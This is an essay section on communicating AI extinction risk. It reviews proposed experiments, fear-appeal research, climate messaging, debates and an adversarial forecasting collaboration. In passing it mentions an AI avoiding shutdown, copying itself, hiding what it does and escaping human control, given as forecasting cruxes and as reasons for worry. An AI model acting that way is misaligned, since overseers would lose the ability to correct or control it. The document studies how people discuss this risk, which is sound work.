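All four versions should have the same speaker, length, request, reasons and objections. They should also state the same probability, because otherwise the experiment would also be testing the effect of the number. A and C might read: "I put the chance at 50%. We should treat superintelligence as deadly until someone gives us good reason not to." B and D might read: "I put the chance at 50%. Whether superintelligence would be deadly is still an open question, so weigh the reasons for yourself."

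Researchers could then see whether presumption works better on average by comparing A and C with B and D. This difference is the main effect of presumption. They could also see whether presumption works better after one opening than after the other, for instance if it persuades people who have just heard about extinction but annoys those who came to hear about jobs. That is an interaction:

(A − B) − (C − D)

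The number of participants needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A reasonable target is 0.1 standard deviations, which is 2.5 points if people's extinction estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

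With N people split equally between the four messages, the main effect compares two halves of the sample. Measured in standard deviations:

- standard error = √(1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2)) = 2/√N
- required sample: 0.1 = 2.8 × 2/√N, so N = 56² = 3,136

The interaction uses four separate averages, each based on only a quarter of the people, and their errors add up:

- standard error = √(4 × 1/(N/4)) = 4/√N
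- required sample: 0.1 = 2.8 × 4/√N, so N = 112² = 12,544

Detecting the main effect therefore requires about 3,100 people, and detecting an interaction of the same size requires four times as many. Halving the effect also quadruples the required sample. If presuming extinction changed estimates by only 1.3 points, about as much as Grace's arguments did, detecting even the main effect would require more than 11,000 people.

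These sample sizes are large but not unrealistic. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for a single experiment, more than enough to detect the main effect. Researchers could also ask for people's estimates before the message and adjust for them. If the estimates before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the required sample would shrink to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original size, which is about 1,600 people for the main effect and 6,400 for the interaction. But people who have just given a number may repeat it to look consistent, as 65% did in Grace's large poll.

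A good version would use several wordings of each of the four messages, so that one clumsy sentence couldn't determine the result. It would also include a fifth group that read something unrelated to AI risk, because comparing only the four messages would show which did best, but not whether any of them was better than saying nothing.

The researchers should then contact everyone again a month later, because none of the studies above measured whether the change lasted. If a fifth of the participants didn't reply, they would need to start with about 3,900 people to have 3,136 left for the main effect.

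## Fear, hope and the belief that something can be done

A person who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone, and still believes it a month later, might join a campaign, or might decide that the cause is lost and stop reading about AI. MacAskill worried that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would produce the second reaction. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, mostly in health campaigns. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat.

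### How fear can lead to inaction

The communication scholar Kim Witte developed an influential account of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in the early 1990s, according to *Post Birth Control Syndrome Narratives on TikTok*, a study of videos about contraception. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, which tested warning labels on sweets, describes how the process begins, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives examples of how it can end. Someone who hears a frightening message goes through these steps:

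1. They judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility).
2. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
3. If it seems serious, they feel afraid and make a second judgement. They ask whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
4. If the answers are encouraging, they try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or getting a vaccination.
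5. If the answers are discouraging, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, reject the message or play down the threat.

After a warning about lung cancer, a smoker who thinks quitting is possible might throw away the cigarettes, while one who has failed to quit five times might change the channel. Terror management theory also predicts that people avoid reminders of death, but in Witte's model they do so mainly when they believe they can't do anything about the threat.

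Under this model, the two framings of AI risk may fail in different ways. A listener who hears that extinction is possible but unsettled may judge the threat too small to bother with and stop at step 2. One who hears that extinction is the expected outcome is more likely to reach step 3, but may then conclude that nothing would help.

Response efficacy is also a harder problem for AI than for smoking. A smoker who quits benefits regardless of what anyone else does. Writing to a representative about superintelligence is easy, but the letter helps only if many other people write too, the government acts, other governments join in, and the resulting rules work.

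### What the meta-analyses found

Witte and Allen (2000) combined the results of many studies in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* and concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour the most when combined with a high-efficacy message, and produced the most defensive reactions when combined with a low-efficacy one. These findings fit Witte's model well. But more defensiveness doesn't necessarily mean that a message backfired, since some people may reject it while others act on it.

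Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), tested the prediction on a much larger scale. They combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total, and compared those who saw a fear appeal with those who saw a milder message or none. They measured the difference in standard deviations:

d = (average with the fear appeal − average without it) / standard deviation

A positive d means that the fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the direction it recommended.

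| Comparison | d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message said that people could act, or that acting would work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message said neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommended a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

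With a d of 0.29, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of those who didn't.

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two versions of the prediction. The strong version is that a fear appeal that says nothing about efficacy makes people less likely to follow its advice, and the weak version is that it only works less well. The evidence supports the weak version and contradicts the strong one, because such appeals still had a positive effect on average.

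The results of these studies varied a lot, so the averages could hide cases where a fear appeal backfired. In a small study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, a fear appeal had an effect of +1.40 when it told people that getting help would be easy and −0.60 when it told them it would be hard. Witte's model predicts this pattern, but each figure comes from only 22 people, so the negative one could be due to chance. In a study by Wong and Cappella, with about 280 people for each figure, the fear appeal had an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low efficacy, so without a convincing remedy it neither helped nor backfired.

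The comparison of high with moderate fear is relevant to the choice between saying "this might kill us" and "this will kill us". Tannenbaum and colleagues used only studies with at least three levels of fear, so that "moderate" meant something in between. Making a message more frightening than that neither helped nor hurt on average, but with 21 samples, the interval includes fair-sized effects in both directions. Raising the stated probability of extinction also differs from simply making a message scarier, because it mostly increases how susceptible the message says listeners are, and they may not believe it.

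None of this shows what happens when a message says outright that the remedy won't work. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) looked at this separately in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons that counted only intentions and behaviour.

| What the fear appeal said about the remedy | d | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.35 | 81 |
| Nothing | 0.18 | 60 |
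| It doesn't work, or may not | 0.23 | 17 |

Fear appeals were significantly more effective when they said that the remedy worked. Appeals that said it didn't work still had a positive effect on average, and were not significantly less effective than those that said nothing about it. This is only weak evidence against the theory that hopelessness paralyses people, because the discouraging messages were fairly mild. One warned that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, but condoms are still well worth using. Researchers seldom test anything bleaker because they consider it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves.

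Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within a single study. Frightening messages that included encouraging information did better than equally frightening ones that left it out or cast doubt on the remedy (d = 0.79). That is more than twice the average effect of fear in their larger analysis (d = 0.31).

A review of 84 papers recommends always saying that the recommended response works. Telling people that they were personally capable of it seemed to add nothing, although only one of the papers had tested this by itself. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six earlier meta-analyses, however, treats personal capability as especially important. It also argues against using threatening health information at all. Both reviews still support spending more of a message on the remedy.

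About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. The 11 on the environment, the subject most like AI, had an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for a similar category, with a confidence interval that almost included zero. Fear appeals may work less well when the remedy depends on millions of other people.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

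A master's student at the University of Oxford applied some of these ideas to AI in an experiment. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article discussed only the risks. The hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and moved on to hope.

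| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risks in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

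Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article also cut the share who chose 1, the lowest rating, to a third of its level in the control group. Readers found this article less credible than the others, which somewhat weakened its effect, but the fear it caused raised their ratings by more than the lost credibility lowered them.

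Support for regulation was highest, by a small margin, among people who read the hopeful article. The student's analysis suggests that this was because the article was more credible and did more to convince readers that regulation would work, not because hope is a better motive than fear. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation. This fits Witte's model, in which fear and efficacy both contribute.

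People who felt more hopeful, however, were less likely to support a pause. A likely reason is that the hopeful article described work already under way. Telling people that experts are making progress is encouraging, but it gives them nothing to do and may even suggest that a pause is unnecessary. A campaigner who wants to add hope to a frightening message may therefore do better to tell people how they can help.

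The student asks readers to treat the results with some caution. She says that this was her first study of the kind, that she had only a summer to do it, that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that she had trouble choosing the right statistical methods. When a campaigner asked what organizations like his should do differently, she said she found it hard to give solid recommendations from this study alone.

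Each condition also had only one article. She wrote all three herself to keep them similar, but acknowledges that they certainly differed in ways other than emotion. To address this, she asked participants what they felt and used their answers in the analysis. But she randomly assigned the articles, not the feelings, so someone who already worried about AI might both feel more afraid and support a pause. If each group had about 300 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations between two articles. It could easily have missed a smaller one, so the three articles may have affected support for regulation differently after all.

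None of the articles presumed extinction. Even the fearful one said that AI *could* lead to catastrophe. The experiment is therefore evidence for frightening people about a possible disaster, but it didn't test calling the disaster nearly certain. It also measured only what people said they supported or intended to do.

### The same dispute about climate change

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether talk of catastrophe motivates people or puts them off. Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting climate change.

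A study of messages about global warming began with an experiment on 97 students (Blackman, 2011). They rated statements such as "people get what they deserve", then read an article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). The dire ending made students who strongly believed in a just world more sceptical about global warming, while the ending about solutions made students less sceptical.

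In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people to unscramble sentences saying either that justice always prevails or that it often doesn't, then measured their scepticism. They report that both experiments support their explanation.

This is a true backfire, unlike the average result in the meta-analyses, but the samples were tiny. In the first experiment, the frightening ending also lacked the solutions that the other ending offered, so the students may have reacted to the apocalypse or to the lack of anything to do about it. An article that described the apocalypse and then the solutions would have helped separate these explanations.

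In a far larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tried 11 short interventions suggested by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Three of the four outcomes they measured improved, and a different intervention worked best for each.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to people's own lives | +2.3% |
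| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

The last outcome required dull, effortful work, whereas sharing a post takes a few seconds. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which uses data from the same project, describes it as an optional, mentally demanding task in which people searched for particular combinations of numbers so that trees would be planted.

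Gloomy material therefore spread well but didn't get people to work harder. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) note in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that some of the interventions that most increased one outcome, such as sharing, clearly reduced another, such as action. These presumably include evoking negative emotions, which increased sharing the most. People may have acted less because they felt despair, or because a demanding exercise had just left them tired or feeling that they had already done enough.

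Sinclair and colleagues think many people who worry about climate change do nothing because they doubt their actions matter. They tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans. Some asked people to imagine a bad future or a good one, and others taught them which actions cut emissions most. The team reports that some exercises encouraged both sharing and action without backfiring, although it measured action by what people said they intended to do.

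The gap between sharing and effort probably exists for AI too. A frightening video about extinction might get millions of views but produce few volunteers, and a campaign that counted only views would overestimate its success. People at Soares's Harvard talk became more worried, but the poll didn't measure what they did afterwards. Vlasceanu's team also found that effects were largely limited to people who weren't already climate sceptics, so a message that motivates worried people may have no effect on doubters.

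Other parts of the climate evidence apply less well to AI. Feinberg and Willer's students heard about a danger that scientists largely agreed on, while experts on AI disagree enormously about extinction. People can also cut some of their own emissions by flying less, whereas almost everything an ordinary person can do about the risk from superintelligence is political.

Climate change also varies in severity, so preventing some of the warming prevents some of the damage. Partial efforts to prevent extinction are valuable too, because with so many lives at stake, lowering its probability by even one percentage point is worth a great deal. Campaigners may need to explain this, since extinction either happens or it doesn't, which can make a partial effort seem worthless, and a small reduction in probability is much harder to see than a prevented flood.

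### Doom unless we stop, and doom whatever we do

Two speakers can both say that extinction is 95% likely if AI companies carry on as they are, and still give their listeners completely different reasons to act. One thinks that a worldwide halt would prevent it. The other thinks that it is too late for anything to help. For someone deciding whether to act, what matters is how much difference the action would make:

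benefit of a halt = chance of extinction without it − chance of extinction with it

The table uses invented numbers, and adds a speaker who leaves the question open but still proposes a halt.

| Message | Without a halt | With a halt | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom unless we stop | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| It could happen, so we should stop | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Doom whatever we do | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

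With these numbers, people have the strongest reason to act when a near-certain warning comes with a remedy, and the weakest when it doesn't. Critics who call confident warnings demotivating are often thinking of the kind without a remedy, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers one. Its title identifies what would kill everyone and implies that we can avoid this by not building it.

Listeners also need to believe that a halt could happen. If they think their campaign would raise the chance of a halt by 1 percentage point, they can expect acting on the first message to reduce the risk by 0.9 points (90 × 0.01). If they agree with Amodei that stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable", they can expect no reduction, and "doom unless we stop" sounds to them like "doom whatever we do". A speaker who leaves the question open could offer them the same 0.9 points by asking for something else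 that would reduce the risk by 15 points, if they thought their campaign would raise the chance of it by 6 points (15 × 0.06).

A speaker who predicts doom unless companies stop therefore has to argue both that a halt would work and that governments could agree to one. Insisting more forcefully on a 95% chance of doom supports neither claim. The speaker could explain how inspectors would monitor the chips needed to train advanced AI, or point to politicians who have already backed a ban. A small, specific request also helps. ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement, a single action within their power, and fear appeals have worked better for single actions than for repeated ones.

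Honesty limits how encouraging a speaker can be. Someone who gives a worldwide halt a 2% chance shouldn't tell an audience that one is close. They can say that a halt would probably save everyone, that governments probably won't agree to one, and that public pressure makes a halt more likely. That still gives people a reason to act.

No published experiment seems to have compared messages that present AI extinction as preventable with messages that present it as inevitable. Such an experiment would need only two messages, both giving a 95% chance of extinction if companies continue developing AI. One would add that a halt would prevent it, and the other that nothing would. Because people readily share alarming material, the researchers should also measure something that takes effort, such as whether participants write a letter to their representative in their own words.

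## How each framing affects the quality of discussion

Someone who writes to their representative about AI extinction has clearly accepted the message, but may never have heard a good objection to it. This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to reach sound conclusions about alignment, and not only to send letters, because bad arguments can persuade people too.

### Measuring a discussion

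Political scientists have a similar problem with parliaments, where a poor speech can still win votes. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues developed the Discourse Quality Index to address it. Coders score each speech in a debate on several scales. A speaker who makes a demand without giving a reason gets 0 for justification, and one who gives at least two complete reasons gets 3. On the scale for counterarguments, speakers score lowest for ignoring them, slightly higher for mentioning them only to belittle them, and highest for finding some value in them.

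The index covers only what speakers say, so coders can't tell from it whether anyone learned anything. For a discussion of AI extinction, four questions seem worth asking:

- Do the speakers give reasons for their claims?
- Do they answer the objections that people actually have?
- Do they treat people who disagree with respect?
- Do listeners end up better informed?

The effect of each framing on the quality of discussion is the hardest to judge, since nobody knows the true chance of extinction and a higher estimate isn't necessarily a better one. A practical test is whether people can explain a view they reject well enough for its supporters to recognize it. Kestin and Soares didn't test this at Harvard, and neither did the Existential Risk Observatory with its articles.

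*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) comes closest to counting the reasons people give for their views on AI risk. The study used several language models to break arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast into premises and label each as a fact, forecast, definition, causal claim or value judgement. The 1,943 conclusions it found typically rested on about five premises each. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47.

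Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. That would make sense if the burden of proof usually falls on the person predicting a disaster. One commenter on a forecasting project complained that a sceptic can skip the detailed argument and just point out that nothing like this has ever happened. But adding premises doesn't make an argument better, because each one could be false.

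About three-quarters of the guests' conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their causal claims and around 40% of their definitions and value judgements, perhaps because these seemed self-evident. When discussing existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causal claims and forecasts, so speakers often leave out the sort of premise a critic would want to dispute.

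The language models had to infer the missing premises, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. The podcast's guests can talk for hours, unlike speakers in a television interview, who probably leave out even more premises.

### Speaking as if it were obvious

Shlegeris's objection to Soares's advice about obviousness was partly about whether a listener gets the chance to bring up a premise like that. He thinks a speaker should talk differently depending on whether listeners already agree with a claim, already disagree, have heard it before and are unsure, or have never thought about it. Those who have never thought about it may accept it as soon as they hear it, or may still not have a view. Listeners are more comfortable with someone who seems to know which of these applies to them.

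Shlegeris argues that treating a contested claim as obvious leaves listeners no natural chance to question it, and he has made this mistake himself. He once gave a talk hoping the audience would push back and discuss their objections, but somebody then wrote a blog post criticising him for acting as if weird beliefs were obvious. He thinks he hadn't made it clear enough that he wanted people to disagree.

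He still recommends confidence, but the kind shown by a speaker who will plainly be fine however the other person reacts. This makes it easier for the other person to relax and say what they really object to. A speaker can be relaxed in this way while saying that a claim is controversial, and people who insist that it's obvious may be tense and defensive.

Soares agreed that it is kind to keep the listener's beliefs in mind and that nobody should be condescending about what is obvious. But he thinks his friends in policy concede too much. In his experience, some people in Washington believe that the scientific consensus is close to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger, and that only a few radicals disagree. Soares thinks "there's actually a pretty big problem here" is much nearer to a consensus. The AI Impacts surveys provide some support for this, and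 correcting a mistake about what researchers think improves a discussion regardless of which side it helps.

But he also calls the lack of consensus a bad sign in itself, because it means the field has come this far without really knowing what it is doing. There is some truth to this, but by this reasoning only broad agreement that AI is safe would be reassuring, and a listener who objects that experts disagree ends up supporting his argument.

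The reader who noticed that Soares's approved sentences all say what "I" think had a similar concern about room to disagree. The reader thought leaving that room was part of what made the sentences courageous, since the speaker trusts the claim to persuade on its own merits. But an "I" statement can still discourage disagreement, as in "I think only a fool could doubt this."

All three were drawing on personal experience. None of them had measured how often listeners speak up.

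### What the doubters object to

A speaker who treats extinction as obvious may also prepare for the wrong objection. After the CAIS statement came out, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed about 1,100 Americans on whether they agreed with it and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, sometimes placing a single answer in several categories.

| Reason for disagreeing with the CAIS statement | Share of those who disagreed |
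|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common complaint was about priorities. The statement placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that those were worse. Others mentioned climate change, which the statement had left out. People younger than the median age were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3%, against 27.8% of older people), though the researchers weren't looking for this difference and say it needs confirming. Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want governments to act on it, so arguing at length that superintelligence would be deadly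 might not address their objection.

The researchers thought the "not yet" answers might surprise people who worry about AI safety. Many respondents seemed to think that because AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. They didn't say that AI would stay harmless or that there would be time to act later. Perhaps they believed one of these and thought it too obvious to mention, which a speaker could find out by asking.

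Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed said outright that AI would not cause extinction, although the statement takes the risk for granted and rejecting that assumption was the most direct way to disagree. The others may have quietly accepted the assumption, which linguists call accommodation. But the share is low partly because the researchers wouldn't have counted an answer like "AI is nothing to worry about," which doesn't mention extinction. They also warn that the reasons people give can be rationalizations, so answering someone's stated objection might not change their mind.

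### One objection, answered two ways

A campaigner speaking at a public library might put the chance of extinction from AI at 50%. A retired teacher in the audience might reply that AI can't do anything like that yet, while climate change is already killing people.

In one version of the evening, the campaigner replies that superintelligence would obviously kill everyone, so climate change will hardly matter. He says Nobel laureates are worried about AI and asks what she knows that they don't. She says she isn't an expert and sits down.

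In the other version, he says she's right about today's systems. He puts the chance of extinction at 50%, though most researchers put it much lower, and whether he is right is an open question. He is worried because nobody knows how to check the goals of a far more capable machine, and finding out may take longer than building one. He doesn't think governments have to choose between addressing this risk and addressing climate change. Then he asks which part she doubts. She says the companies would surely notice a problem in time. He thinks they might, if it developed slowly, but he explains why he is less hopeful about a system that can hide what it is doing.

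The second conversation is better on all four measures. In the first, the campaigner gives no reason except other people's reputations, answers neither of her points and is slightly rude. She learns nothing about the argument, and he never finds out what she really doubts.

But the comparison is unfair to presumption framing, because in the first version the campaigner also talks as if his claim were obvious. He could presume extinction without doing that: "I start from the view that a machine like this would kill us unless someone can show how to check its goals, and so far nobody has. If you think the companies would catch the problem in time, tell me why, because that would change my mind." She still has the burden of proof, but she knows what she would have to show. This may be a better conversation than the open one, where she has to work out which doubts matter.

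Open-question framing can also lead to poor discussion. If a campaigner says only that nobody knows and everyone should make up their own mind, he has given no reasons and made no claim that a listener could object to.

The hypothetical conversation suggests that discussion suffers when speakers treat the extinction claim as obvious, rather than when they merely presume it. Nobody seems to have tested this by recording real conversations under both framings and counting the objections. The studies of podcast guests and of people who rejected the CAIS statement show only that speakers leave disputed premises unstated and that doubters don't all have the same doubt.

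A confident claim might also lead critics to argue about the confidence. Bensinger complains that MacAskill did this in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger reads the book as arguing that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it, so he thinks calling it overconfident doesn't answer its argument. He has a point about what deserves discussion, but leaving "probably" out of the title invites that criticism.

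### The Munk Debate

In a formal debate, someone has the job of raising objections. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate, held one on AI on 22 June 2023. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

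Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds, which the moderator called a possible record for the series. After the debate, support had fallen to 64% and opposition had risen to 36%, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, officially won.

The result is less reliable than it looks. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system failed at the end and the organizers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt doesn't know how many people replied. If 500 had, chance alone could have shifted the second figure by about 4 points either way, even assuming they were a random sample of the audience, which they probably weren't.

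Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show that, because they reveal only the difference between the people who switched in each direction:

switched against the motion − switched in favour = 3%

A net shift of 3 points against could mean that 3% of the audience switched against and nobody switched in favour. It could also mean that 20% switched against and 17% switched in favour, so that more than a third of the audience changed sides. Kestin and Soares could distinguish these cases at Harvard because they matched each person's answers before and after.

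A vote also measures persuasion, and people who watched the same debate disagreed about which side had argued better. Von Wendt, who admits that he is heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had by far the stronger arguments and that their opponents mostly repeated that people have always been afraid of new technology. One sceptical reader of his post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, and that Tegmark had relied on appeals to authority and tried to reverse the burden of proof. Yet the reader moved towards Bengio's position, because the side they agreed with had told them nothing new.

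Some objections went unanswered. According to another reader, Mitchell said a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals, and neither opponent gave the standard reply that it might understand the goals and not care about them. Mitchell also called her opponents' concerns "ungrounded speculations", which would score badly for respect.

Even an attentive supporter could leave the debate misinformed. In his summary, von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

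Von Wendt concluded that Bengio might have done better with someone like Yudkowsky as his partner, because a more extreme ally would have made Bengio seem moderate. Such a pairing may be a good way to win a vote, but it wouldn't have helped the audience judge the arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI much more time to work out together why they disagreed, in a project known as an adversarial collaboration. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. All 11 concerned participants were specialists.

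*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports each group's median answers. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
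| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or another severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

By the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to greater attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

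The project failed to persuade, but the discussion went rather well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately, both during the project and in later surveys. This is probably the clearest evidence that discussion can go well without being persuasive.

The participants also found out what they disagreed about. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century, but the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, it has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

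Each group looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, evaluators would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how a good crux would work for a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming discovery. If it happens, their estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 0.41%. The average has to match what they believe now:

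0.20 × 3.37 + 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 1

Even bad news that tripled this person's estimate would leave it below 4%. A campaigner who hopes one more argument or incident will raise a sceptic's estimate to 50% is expecting far too much.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' top questions were mostly about progress in alignment research. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A speaker who explains their own biggest worry may therefore fail to address the listener's main doubt.

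Some of the sceptics thought the danger was important despite their low estimates. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". A debate about whether extinction is the default outcome would have set this person against people who wanted much the same policies.

The project was small, and its participants were far from typical members of the public. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, paid for it and helped find the concerned participants. Rosenberg (2025) later published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which presents them as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

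Scholars in other fields seem to change their minds slightly more easily. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. They could test this with experiments, which nobody can do for extinction.

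Karger has defended asking for numbers in this kind of work. Published probabilities let people say that they are much less worried than the experts, or that the experts have missed something, and the discussion can start from there. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such figures can mislead because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness. Both views can be right if people use the numbers to find disagreements rather than settle them.

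### Pressure among specialists

For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think deferring to peers in this way is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence. But people also defer to their peers to fit in, and the project couldn't distinguish between these two reasons.

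Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who thinks AI risk is important, says that people who work on it face social pressure to accept high estimates. He is uneasy about figures such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He also argues that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. People who find the case for extinction convincing may spend years improving it, while those who don't will usually work on something else. Newcomers then find many polished arguments for that case and few against it, even if everyone they talk to is honest.

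A commenter on the collaboration argued that people in AI safety would find it hard to give up their views because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. The commenter accepted that the forecasters could have biases too.

The discussion under von Wendt's post shows how this pressure can feel. The sceptic who had preferred LeCun and Mitchell noticed many downvotes and offered to continue in private. Von Wendt encouraged them to carry on in public, saying he had been downvoted too. Several comments in the exchange, apparently the sceptic's, now read only "canceled". But the sceptic had begun by calling the whole site an echo chamber and some of its central ideas "incoherent bullshit", so readers may have been voting against the tone.

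People also face pressure to understate their concern about extinction. Those who warn about it are routinely called "doomers", whether they put the chance at 10% or 95%. The label makes their view sound like a matter of temperament, so others can dismiss it without answering it. Calling the subject science fiction has much the same effect. A researcher who expects this reaction may keep quiet about a real worry, or give a lower number in public than in private.

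*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes much of the lasting disagreement about AI to vested interests, mostly financial, which lead to motivated reasoning and groupthink. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to prefer low estimates of extinction risk, while an organization that raises money to prevent extinction has a reason to prefer high ones. Both motives exist, but that doesn't show which has distorted the debate more, and no one has measured either well enough to say whether it has made specialists' published estimates too high or too low.

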